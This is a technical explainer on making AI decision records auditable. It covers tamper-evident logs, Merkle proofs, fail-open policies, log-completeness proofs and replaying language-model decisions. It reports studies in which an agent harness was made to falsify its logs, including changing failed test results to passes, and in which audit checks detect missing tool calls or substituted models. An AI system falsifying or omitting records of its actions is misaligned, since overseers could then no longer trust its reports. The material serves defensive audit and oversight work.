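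Storing 864 gigabytes a day is expensive enough to make sampling attractive. Keeping a random 1% of records would reduce this to 8.64 gigabytes, and the 4.3 million records kept each day would be plenty for estimating how often the system declines payments or how its scores are drifting.

However, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing any particular disputed decision. If 200 customers complain, the company can expect to have records for two of them. Even a large number of records from other people's payments can't show whether the model treated this customer's device as new.

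A better rule keeps every decline and samples only the approvals. It would keep the record of the payment and, if the platform treated removals like declines, the record of the video. But it would probably lose the record of the table, since the automatic check allowed that call. It would also lose the records of most payments that later turn out to be fraud or money laundering, because the system had approved them.

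Removing duplicates carries a similar risk. A variant of Nitro drops repeated events within a one-second window, which reduced its overhead by a further 34% on average. But two identical payment attempts in the same second are separate decisions, and the customer may dispute only the second.

At 864 gigabytes a day, half a year of full records takes up about 158 terabytes. A company that needs to save space can instead keep a small record of every decision and delete bulky debugging data.

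### What the Agent Flight Recorder costs

Protecting records against later changes also takes time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the delay in their Agent Flight Recorder by adding one layer at a time and recording 10,000 events with each version. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 of every 100 events finish.

| Version | Median | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
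| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Structured fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Plus hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Plus batches of 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Plus a signed blockchain transaction per batch | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The hash chain, which links each entry to the one before, adds about 42 microseconds to every event. Batching and signing barely change the median because they happen only once every 100 events. The event that completes a batch waits about 4 milliseconds while the recorder computes a joint hash for all 100. In the full version, it waits another 26 milliseconds while the recorder prepares and signs a transaction that will publish the hash on a blockchain.

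A system with a deadline has to allow for the recorder's slowest cases, not just its median of 48 microseconds. At 5,000 decisions a second, one in 100 means 50 decisions every second. An extra 30 milliseconds would use more than half of a 50-millisecond limit. If the logging makes a payment miss its deadline, it changes the decision, because the payment service applies its default instead.

The delay would also hold up other decisions, because the recorder has a single writer and records nothing else during those 30 milliseconds. At 5,000 decisions a second, a new batch of 100 arrives every 20 milliseconds but takes about 35 milliseconds to handle, so the backlog would keep growing. The full version can handle only about 2,900 events a second, although a calculation from its median alone would give about 20,000.

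To avoid this, the writer can close a batch, hand it to a separate worker and start the next one immediately. The entries in a closed batch no longer change, so the worker can hash and sign them later. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect production systems to submit the transaction this way.

The worker still has to keep up. At 5,000 decisions a second, it couldn't do so with batches of 100. A batch of 1,000 gives it 200 milliseconds, and hashing and signing would need only about 66 milliseconds even if the joint hash took ten times as long. But larger batches leave the newest records unsigned for longer.

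A faster program would help too. The Flight Recorder is a Python prototype. Beshane's program, written in Rust, hashed and signed a batch of 100 records in 0.12 milliseconds and a batch of 100,000 in 97 milliseconds.

The test has limits beyond the choice of language. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated the events artificially and took the mix of tool calls from public documentation. They also replayed 38 events from five real coding tasks, and the full version added about 14 microseconds at the median. But 38 events are too few to measure a 99th percentile, and none involved an approval or one agent delegating to another.

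The test also timed how long the recorder spent on each event, which doesn't show how long events would wait if many arrived together. Shaw's method measures that wait better because it sends requests on a random schedule, whether or not the server is keeping up, and counts the delay from the moment each request was due. The slowest cases are still hard to measure reliably. At 20 decisions a second, Shaw's 99th-percentile delay ranged from 42 to 538 milliseconds over five repetitions.

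### Comparing other benchmarks

Other recent papers report much higher speeds. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 22.4 microseconds per event, or about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, compared with 0.24 microseconds per event for plain logging. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 log entries a second with under 5 megabytes of memory. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares mechanisms whose speeds range from about 130 actions to over a million events a second.

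Most of this spread probably comes from differences in what each test timed. The slowest figure in that comparison is for authorising an action, while the fastest is for logging operating-system events with special hardware. *CUSTOS* (2026) is unusually clear that its throughput test covers only linking records in memory and leaves out the network, writing to disk and combining hashes into batches. In Beshane's results, waiting for the disk cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Before relying on a figure, a buyer should find out whether the test waited for the record to be written to disk.

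### When recording fails

Eventually a disk will fill up or a database will stop, and the system will have to either act without a record or not act. Engineers call the first behavior fail-open and the second fail-closed.

For payments, it is usually better to fail open, which means applying the model's decision as usual rather than approving everything. If the record store stopped for 20 seconds, a fail-closed service would turn away 100,000 payments, nearly all legitimate. A company can often refund or reverse a payment that should not have gone through.

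A system that fails open should still keep some record. In Shaw's system, before the client software lets a call run without a decision from the central service, it writes a gap marker to its local disk to note the missing decision. A payment service can do better by saving the full record locally until the main store returns. The records from an hour's outage would take up 36 gigabytes. If the local disk also fails, the service can at least count the decisions it didn't record.

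The agent should wait for the record to be saved before deleting the table, because a deleted table can't be restored without a backup, and a few minutes' delay to a tidying job does little harm. Janus is built for such cases. When it controls the connection to the tool, it holds an action back until the record of the decision permitting it is safely on disk. The system should save the command and the check's verdict before the deletion, and the result afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the auditor will find a permission without a result and will have to check the database to see whether the table still exists.

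*HardLog*, an earlier system for ordinary computers, applies the same distinction within one machine. It secures the log entry for a rare, critical event on a separate device before the event may run, and secures all other entries there within 15 milliseconds. Programs ran 6.3% slower on average.

Shaw tested both policies on 17,810 calls and, in some runs, crashed the database, the decision service or a cache partway through. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission, and every fail-open call left a decision record, a gap marker or both. The 65 calls with both could mislead an auditor who counts recorded and unrecorded actions separately. The software fails open by default, even for agents whose rules it is supposed to enforce, so a company that wants deletions to stop during an outage has to change the setting.

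Failing open gives attackers a reason to disable the recorder, since anyone who can fill its disk can then act without leaving a full record. One safeguard is to limit how long the payment service can fail open. After ten minutes, for example, it could decline large payments while still accepting small ones.

The video falls between the other two. The platform can keep retrying for a few seconds before it removes anything, unless the content is dangerous enough that even a short delay would do harm.

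### Explaining at once or later

The company can also explain the declined payment later, provided that it has kept the inputs and the model. If customers disputed one in 10,000 decisions, the company would explain 43,200 a day instead of 432 million. This would save considerable computation, because attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score, often run the model many times per decision.

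The model takes up little space by comparison. At two bytes each, the 7 billion parameters of Ant's model take up 14 gigabytes, less than the decision records from half an hour in the example above. The company also has to keep the software that runs the model and any reference data the explanation method uses.

When rules are fixed, an explanation produced later can be as good as an immediate one. PayPal's gateway first gathers the facts about a request, then passes them to a policy that only returns a verdict. Anyone with the recorded facts and the same version of the policy can rerun it and see which rule applied. Janus works similarly, so an auditor can rederive every verdict from the log.

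Some explanations are needed before any dispute arises. An analyst reviewing a flagged payment needs to see the reasons, and some companies must send reasons to customers. Even then, the explanation rarely has to delay the decision. A background process can compute it a few seconds later, while the same model is still in use, and add it to the record with its own timestamp. A company that rents its model from a supplier should do this routinely, since the supplier may withdraw the model before anyone complains.

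The system should save any text that a model writes during the decision as soon as the model produces it, because a second run may produce different wording. This includes the captions that ByteDance's moderation system writes and any reasons that an automatic check writes before it allows an agent's command.

To stop analysts from trying methods until one gives a convenient answer, the company can choose the method and its settings in advance and store their version number in each decision record. Analysts can still try other methods, but they must also report the result of the one chosen in advance.

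## Protecting records from alteration and finding missing ones

A company can change a decision record after storing it. Suppose the customer whose 500-euro payment failed complains, and an employee raises the recorded score from 0.80 to 0.95 to make the decline look less marginal. An auditor who receives only the edited record can't detect the change. Tamper-evident storage would give the auditor a mismatch to find, though it wouldn't prevent the edit. It helps much less when the software never wrote a record.

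### A chain of three records

Most tamper-evident logs start with a hash chain, which Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied to audit logs in a 1999 paper. Each record stores the hash of the record before it. The software then computes the record's own hash from everything in it, including that stored hash. The table shows the declined payment between two others. Its hashes are invented and cut to four characters from the usual 64.

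| Record | Contents | Stored hash of the record before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 euros; score 0.12; approved | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 500 euros; score 0.80; declined | 7c1e | b390 |
| 3 | 35 euros; score 0.31; approved | b390 | 04fa |

If the employee changes the score in record 2, its hash also changes, for example to e52d. Record 3 still contains the old hash, b390, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch. Deleting record 2 also leaves a mismatch, because record 3 then follows a record whose hash is 7c1e. Swapping two records causes a mismatch too.

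The employee can edit or delete record 3 without breaking any link, because no record follows it. The employee can also edit record 2, put e52d into record 3, recompute record 3's hash and do the same for any later records. At the speed of Beshane's program, someone could rebuild a whole day's chain of 432 million payments in about seven minutes. The auditor can detect the rebuilt chain only by comparing it with a hash stored where the employee couldn't change it.

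Schneier and Kelsey also point out that once an intruder fully controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can trust the new entries. The log can protect at most the entries written before that moment. Later designs accept this limit.

### Proving that one record belongs to a batch

To check one payment against the end of a chain, an auditor would need every record in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes of a batch in pairs until only one is left, called the root. For the three records, with H as the hash function:

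L1 = H(record 1), L2 = H(record 2), L3 = H(record 3)

A = H(L1, L2)

B = H(L3, L3)

root = H(A, B)

L3 appears twice because the tree needs an even number of hashes at each level, and Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder repeats the last one to fill the gap. To prove that record 2 was in the batch, the company gives the auditor record 2, L1 and B. The auditor hashes record 2 to get L2, combines it with L1 to get A, and combines A with B. If the result equals the root, record 2 was in the batch in exactly this form, because finding different contents with the same hash is infeasible in practice.

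The auditor never sees the other two payments, only hashes. The proof also stays short as the batch grows. For a batch of all 432 million payments in a day, the proof needs 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

The Flight Recorder links its batches as well. It hashes the root of each batch together with the result for the batch before:

R(t) = H(root of batch t, R(t−1))

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one refers to a value that no longer exists.

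### Publishing the root

The records, chain and trees are all stored on the company's own computers, where someone with enough access can rebuild them. The company can guard against this by publishing R(t) somewhere it can't edit. If the employee changes record 2 in November, the rebuilt tree's root won't match the one published in September. The published value is also dated, so the company can't write a record in November and pass it off as two months old.

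The Flight Recorder publishes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers share. Each entry contains the 32-byte value and a link to the previous entry, but no data from the records themselves. The cost depends on how often the company publishes, not on how many records it has. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and projected that each entry would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about 0.2 cents on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. A payment company that published once a minute would therefore pay about $9,900 a day on Ethereum or $3.30 a day on the cheaper network.

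Publishing a root once a minute leaves the latest minute of records exposed. At 5,000 decisions a second, an intruder could rewrite up to 300,000 records before the next root is published. The company could also publish late on purpose, so someone outside the company has to check that the entries arrive on schedule.

### What the checks detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. They edited, deleted and reordered events. They also created versions of the log that share a beginning and then diverge, which would let a company show one to a regulator and another to a customer.

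| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Plus batches | Plus publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rival history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of the checks raised a false alarm. The chain's 90% means it caught nine positions out of ten, missing only the last event. Batching caught that one too, because the recorder had already stored every event's hash when it completed the batch. Only publication detected rival histories, since each version is consistent in itself and showing which came first requires a root that outsiders already hold.

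Tallam (2026) ran a similar test in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, with 2,000 deletions at random positions. A hash chain alone exposed 88.2% of them. The missed deletions had all removed the final record, and the check exposed every deletion once it also used regular signed statements of the chain's latest hash. If each log lost one record, the 11.8% miss rate implies that the logs were only eight or nine records long. In a log of 10,000 records, a random deletion would remove the last one once in 10,000 tries on average.

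So neither 90% nor 88.2% is an estimate of how often a real chain would fail. But an intruder doesn't choose records at random, and will often want to delete the latest one because it shows what the intruder has just done. Crashes also remove records from the end, as they did in Shaw's tests. Batching helps with the newest records only after the batch is complete, and only if the intruder can't rewrite the stored hashes as well.

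### Whom an outsider has to trust

A blockchain is one of several places to put a root. They differ mainly in whom an outsider has to trust.

| Method | How it works | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The log's operator signs a list of hashes at intervals | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Timestamping authority | An outside service signs the hash together with the time | The authority |
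| Transparency log | An outside operator adds the hash to a public list that can only grow | The operator of the list |
| Public blockchain | Many computers keep the same public ledger | That the network stays available and doesn't reverse old entries |

Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in the company's cloud, uses signed digests. These take little computation and work well unless Amazon is a party to the dispute, because Amazon holds the signing key and could sign a second version of the log. A timestamping authority can't alter a company's log, but it signs whatever hash it receives, so the company could have two conflicting versions stamped on the same day and later produce the more convenient one.

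Transparency logs address this by giving everyone the same list. They are modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system published in 2013 that publicly logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so that a site's owner can spot one issued by mistake. It made Merkle proofs a standard way to audit a list that only grows.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets the parties avoid agreeing in advance on whom to trust. This is true of where the root is published, but the parties must still know which blockchain account belongs to the company. Otherwise, the company could publish a different history from each of two accounts. The blockchain also doesn't hold the records, so someone must keep them and be willing to hand them over. The researchers didn't test their method against the others. They say a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal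 audits, and a transparency log or timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper when the auditor is known beforehand.

A blockchain would add little for the declined payment, because the bank and its supervisor already know each other. It would be more useful for the deleted table if the agent belonged to one company and the database to another, and neither accepted the other's choice of witness.

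### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Even a log that passes all these checks can have records missing. Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source logging tool, that a company that keeps its own chain can delete a day of embarrassing records and rebuild the rest. The article's remedy is an outside witness that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. This would expose the deletion, but not an action that the software never logged.

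Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of sealing can fix this. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm in March, and that the agent and the team running it write the only log. The log lists two emails, both approved. Two different histories fit it:

- The agent sent those two emails and no others, so the claim is true.
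- The agent also sent a third email that nobody approved and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.

The auditor reads the same log in both cases and so has to reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and depositing the latest hash with an outsider don't help, because an email that never entered the log affects none of them.

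The proof is short, and it relies on a distinction financial auditors have long made between whether the recorded events happened and whether someone recorded every event. It is useful because it shows that better cryptography can't establish whether every event was recorded. But it assumes that the agent could act without leaving a trace in anyone else's records. If every email had to pass through a mail gateway run by another team, the gateway's log would show the third email, and the two histories would no longer look alike.

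Disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One sent email with no logged approval disproves the claim that every email was approved before it went out, provided the approval log is complete for the period. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email.

In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four. The extra email doesn't prove that the log is incomplete, because a person might have sent it from the same account. The verdict on that email stays "undecidable" until another record shows which program sent it. The firm in the example also lost an hour of its approval log while moving data to new storage. No approval survives for an email sent in that hour, but reporting a violation would be a mistake because the approval may have been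 in the lost hour. The auditor should report the loss as a separate failing.

### Deleting calls on purpose

Companies sometimes test an agent by running the same case several times and checking whether it repeats its decision and tool calls. High agreement can make the records look reliable. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested whether agreement would reveal missing calls.

Two small language models each worked through eight invented accounting cases three times, for 48 runs in all. In four cases the model had to fetch three values with tools, and in the other four the prompt contained them. Each model's three runs of a case produced the same decision and the same recorded calls. Khatchadourian then made two damaged copies of each record, one without its first call and one without any calls, and checked the copies in several ways.

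| Check | First call deleted | All calls deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated runs | Still perfect | Still perfect |
| Format check | 0 of 48 flagged | 0 of 48 flagged |
| List of required tools | 24 of 48 flagged | 24 of 48 flagged |
| Comparison with the dispatcher's record | 48 of 48 flagged | 48 of 48 flagged |

Agreement stayed perfect because three records missing the same call still match. Checking against the list of required tools caught the deletions where the case required the tools, but missed them in the 24 runs where they were optional. The dispatcher, the part of the program that carries out tool calls, had separately logged each call as it finished. Comparing that log with the records exposed every deletion and flagged no undamaged record.

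The deletions were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often real logs lose calls. Both records also came from the same program, so an action that bypassed the dispatcher would be missing from both. The dispatcher's record is therefore a useful check against faulty logging, but it isn't the independent evidence that Zhao's argument requires.

### A second writer outside the program

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a record that does come from outside. An agent's harness is the program that passes the model's tool calls to the tools and usually writes the log. The researchers made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check, because the hashes were computed from the false versions.

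Logs also lose content without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason from the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the program that wrote it.

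The proposed remedy is a separate ledger, kept by a program that the harness can't control. It records the harness's traffic with the model, every process the harness starts, and every file it changes. A script then compares the ledger with the harness's log. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and an entry found only in the log was invented or edited.

In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the runs. The script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, the script found 109 of 115 alterations, but the original rules also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because of one harmless feature of the log formats. After the researchers added exemptions, only one false alarm remained. A company with its own log format would probably need to tune the rules in a similar way.

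Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute for the ledger. Without it, the best of three language models at telling altered logs from honest ones detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest logs. Groups of three people, voting by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

A harness could also falsify the tool results it sends to the model, and the recorded traffic would then contain the false version. In 14 runs, the researchers had a harness change any failed software test result to a pass before sending it to the model. A test failed in 11 of those runs, and the ledger exposed the change in all 11 because it had separately recorded the test program's exit code. The ledger has less evidence for checking the last tool result of a run, which never goes back to the model and so can be compared only with the exit code.

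The company operating the ledger could falsify that too. The model's provider keeps its own copy of each call, which allows a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the copies of 708 calls and found each one identical to its record in the ledger.

All these runs lasted seven minutes or less, and a ledger for agents that work for days would be much bulkier. But most companies already have some second record to compare against. The database server can log deletions, which would show whether "orders_old" was the only table the agent removed. A payment gateway can count the requests it sends to the fraud service. If it counts 432,000,000 in a day and the record store holds 431,999,000, 1,000 records are missing, about what a crash would lose from a 200-millisecond buffer. Comparing request identifiers as well as totals shows which payments are missing from the record store. For videos, the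 company can compare its removal records with the list of files its delivery service stopped showing.

Where no second record exists, processors that can sign a statement of exactly which program they are running could offer partial assurance. An outsider could use that statement to check that the gateway for tool calls was running a published version that records everything passing through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this but haven't built it. The gateway would still miss anything an agent did through another route to the database.

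### How long to keep the records

A company can also lose evidence by deleting it on schedule. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is "at least six months", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records required by financial services law. Like Article 12, these duties don't apply yet.

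The six-month minimum probably won't cover the declined payment, because of the Act's exception for fraud detection. The company would have to base its retention period on other laws and on how long customers have to complain. Even where the minimum applies, six months can be too short. If a customer complains on the last day of a six-month complaint period, the record could be deleted while the company is still investigating.

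Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. A company that rents a model may not control the provider's copies of its calls, and the provider may delete them much sooner. If the provider kept them for 30 days and a dispute began on day 60, the outside check that Dai and colleagues used would no longer be possible. The company should retrieve the copies it may need before they expire and give their hashes to an outside witness, so that it can later show it has not edited them since.

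Tallam notes that a company that deletes old records from the chain has to keep the Merkle roots and proofs, or accept a date before which nobody can verify the log.

### Erasing one person's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often gives people the right to have their personal data erased, which is difficult to do in a log designed to expose deletions. The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The Flight Recorder puts only a short entry in the chain, with a number, a time, the tool's name and a hash of the full contents. It stores the contents separately and can encrypt each record's contents with a separate key. If the company destroys that key, nobody can read the contents, but the chain still passes its checks because the entry hasn't changed.

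Separate keys also help with audits. An auditor investigating three decisions out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those records and checks their hashes against the chain, but cannot read the other 997.

The Flight Recorder doesn't store these keys individually. It computes a key for each batch from one master secret, and then a key for each record from the batch key:

batch key = F(master secret, batch number)

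record key = F(batch key, record number)

This saves storage but complicates erasure. Deleting a record key doesn't make the record unreadable while the batch key exists, because anyone holding the batch key can compute the record key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company has to destroy or replace the batch key. By the same reasoning, the company has to destroy the master secret too, since it can be used to regenerate the batch key. Destroying either makes other people's records unreadable unless the company first encrypts them again under new keys. A court that obtains the batch key can also read the whole batch.

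A company that expects many erasure requests would do better with a random key for each record. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 432 million daily payments take up about 14 gigabytes, less than 2% of the space the records need. To erase a record, the company then has to delete that record's key from every backup.

Even after that, some information about the person remains. A time accurate to the millisecond could link an entry to a line in the customer's bank statement. If the contents have few possible values, someone could also work them out from the hash by hashing every plausible combination of amount, device and score until one matched. Adding a long random number to the contents before hashing prevents this, provided the company encrypts the number along with the contents.

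It is unsettled whether destroying keys counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does, and say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone can link the remaining entries to a person. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period doesn't settle whether a company must erase a record, because the Act lets data-protection law override that minimum, while the GDPR exempts from erasure data that a company must keep to meet a legal obligation. A company that receives an erasure request in the third month needs legal advice on that record before it destroys the key, because it can't undo the deletion.

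## Re-running a model on a past decision

Even an unaltered record can be wrong, for example about which version of the fraud model computed the score. An auditor can look for such errors by replay, which means running the decision again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. The payment's record lists version 41 and a score of 0.80. If version 41 returns that score from the recorded inputs and version 40 returns 0.62, the record is very probably right about the version. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because some models can return different scores from the same inputs.

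### A tree-based fraud model

Ant uses a neural network, but many fraud models consist of decision trees, which are easier to replay. Suppose model 41 is one of these. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the device is new, and ends in a number. The model adds up the numbers from several hundred trees and converts the total, *z*, into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

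A total of 1.386 gives 0.80. The same inputs follow the same branches in every tree, so the replay should return 0.80 if the company kept the model file, the code and the point-in-time inputs. The code includes the software that runs the model, since a newer version might treat missing values differently. The inputs also have to be unrounded. If a tree splits on whether the customer's average payment exceeds 83.332 euros, and 83.334 was recorded as 83.33, the replay takes the wrong branch.

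The replay can reach a different decision if someone has to look up an input again. The record of the declined payment lists the amount, the device and the number of recent payments. Suppose the model also used the merchant's number of chargebacks over the past 30 days, but nobody copied that number into the record. (A chargeback is a payment that the card issuer takes back from the merchant, usually because the customer disputed it.) On 14 September the merchant had six. In November the auditor looks up the current figure and finds one. The trees that test for more than four chargebacks now add 0.35 less to the total, so *z* falls to 1.036 and the score to 0.74. That is below the threshold of 0.75, so the replay approves the payment.

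The auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had malfunctioned or that someone had edited the score. Asking the database for the 30 days up to 14 September may not help, because it may date each chargeback by the original payment and so include disputes that customers raised in October. The auditor can at least replay the decision with every plausible number of chargebacks. If the payment fails with five or more and passes with four or fewer, the auditor still needs the original number to settle the matter.

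### Why a language model's answer can change

The moderation model in the video case is a language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every possible next token, the model computes a raw number called a logit, and *y* and *n* in the video's record are the logits for "yes" and "no". A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often differs between runs.

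The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact total is 1012. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds this to 1000, and does the same twice more, so its total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4), which becomes 1000 + 8 and rounds to 1010.

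The order of addition, and therefore the rounding in a user's result, depends on how many other requests reach the server at about the same time. The server combines these requests into a batch and processes them together on a graphics processor, or GPU. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a GPU that has two processing units. If the batch contains one request, the GPU splits that request's sum between the units, as in the second calculation above. If the batch contains four, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, and the unit adds each request's numbers from left to right.

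Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified variation in batch size as the main cause of nondeterminism. The company's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results, which contradicted many engineers' explanation that the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. A server that receives exactly the same batch returns the same output, but an auditor who resubmits only the disputed request is running a different batch and may get a different output.

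The researchers then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so later differences multiply. A moderation model that answers only "yes" or "no" avoids this build-up, but its score can still vary between runs.

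Some differences arise because the prompt has changed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 prompts inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed, and the results differed for up to 37.6% of the test problems in a comparison that otherwise showed no differences. The decision record should therefore contain the full text that reached the model, including anything the software added.

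### Making every run identical

Batch invariance means that a model's output for one request doesn't depend on how many requests the server processes with it. Engineers achieve this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, to always add numbers in the same order. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical.

The rewritten kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest order of operations for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving one kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds.

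Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added modes of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's 42-second result. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes vLLM's mode as a beta, but the models tested with it include some that accept video. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that its candidate cases of safety judgments changing with the batch disappeared in vLLM's mode.

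These modes don't work equally well for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch size and three other things a server may change, such as whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches under all four kinds of change. Llama 3.1 is on vLLM's list of tested models and Gemma 3 is not, so a company should check that list before relying on the mode.

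Qin and colleagues also built a program, Vosti, and used computer-checked proofs to verify that it returns identical logits on a fixed setup. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and either program's ordinary mode.

A company that runs its own test can also get a perfect result by accident. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested a small model with ordinary kernels. With 512-token texts, batching changed nothing at any of the three batch sizes tried. With 384-token texts, more than half of the model's steps changed in batches of 8 or 16, but none changed in batches of 32. The test therefore has to cover the text lengths and batch sizes that the live system uses.

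CoRun avoids rewriting most kernels. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches of a fixed size, filling any empty slots with dummy requests. In one test, a generation step took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, compared with 19.4 for ordinary processing and 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels. Its guarantee holds only while the hardware and software stay the same.

### Checking only the requests that need it

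A batch-invariant mode slows down every request on the server, even if only one has to be repeatable. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42* with 11 simultaneous requests. The server generated 931 tokens a second in ordinary mode. When one of the 11 requests needed repeatable output, SGLang had to process all of them in its slower mode, and the rate fell to 415. The researchers' own system, also called LLM-42, generated 911 tokens a second in the same situation.

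LLM-42 first generates a run of tokens in the ordinary way. It then recomputes them in a batch of fixed shape, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens to the user. If they differ, it keeps everything before the first difference, uses the recomputed token there, discards the rest and continues generating. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no correction. In the worst workload, when every request needed repeatable output, LLM-42 regenerated about 11% of the tokens.

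A yes-or-no moderation model would need only part of LLM-42's method. It avoids mixing prompts from different requests, which makes the first token of each answer repeatable. The later checks would matter for a system that writes a caption, as ByteDance's does.

The platform has to turn on LLM-42 or a batch-invariant mode before the model makes the decision. If an auditor first turns it on in November to review a video removed in September, the model will give the same answer on every run, but that answer may differ from the original. The platform can't know which users will complain, so it would have to mark every moderation request as needing repeatable output. It could leave other traffic on the same server, such as a chat assistant's, unmarked.

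### Allowing for small differences

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that works on ordinary output. It tests whether the differences between a replay and the record are small enough for rounding to explain.

When the temperature is above zero, many systems add random noise to the logits and then take the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that reproduces it exactly. The auditor therefore needs the seed as well as the prompt and the recorded text. A trusted copy of the model processes the whole text in one pass and determines which token it would have chosen at each position. The check then computes:

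difference = (L_a + T × g_a) − (L_r + T × g_r)

Here L is a token's logit, g its noise and T the temperature. The letter *a* marks the auditor's token and *r* the recorded one. The difference is zero if the two tokens are the same, and small if the recorded token scored only slightly lower. A large difference suggests that another model or setting produced the text.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the check could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, which a provider might substitute to save money. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. Before using the check, the auditor has to measure how much legitimate runs differ. For one model, running on different GPU types added so much harmless variation that the standard check couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature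 of 1.1 from 1.0.

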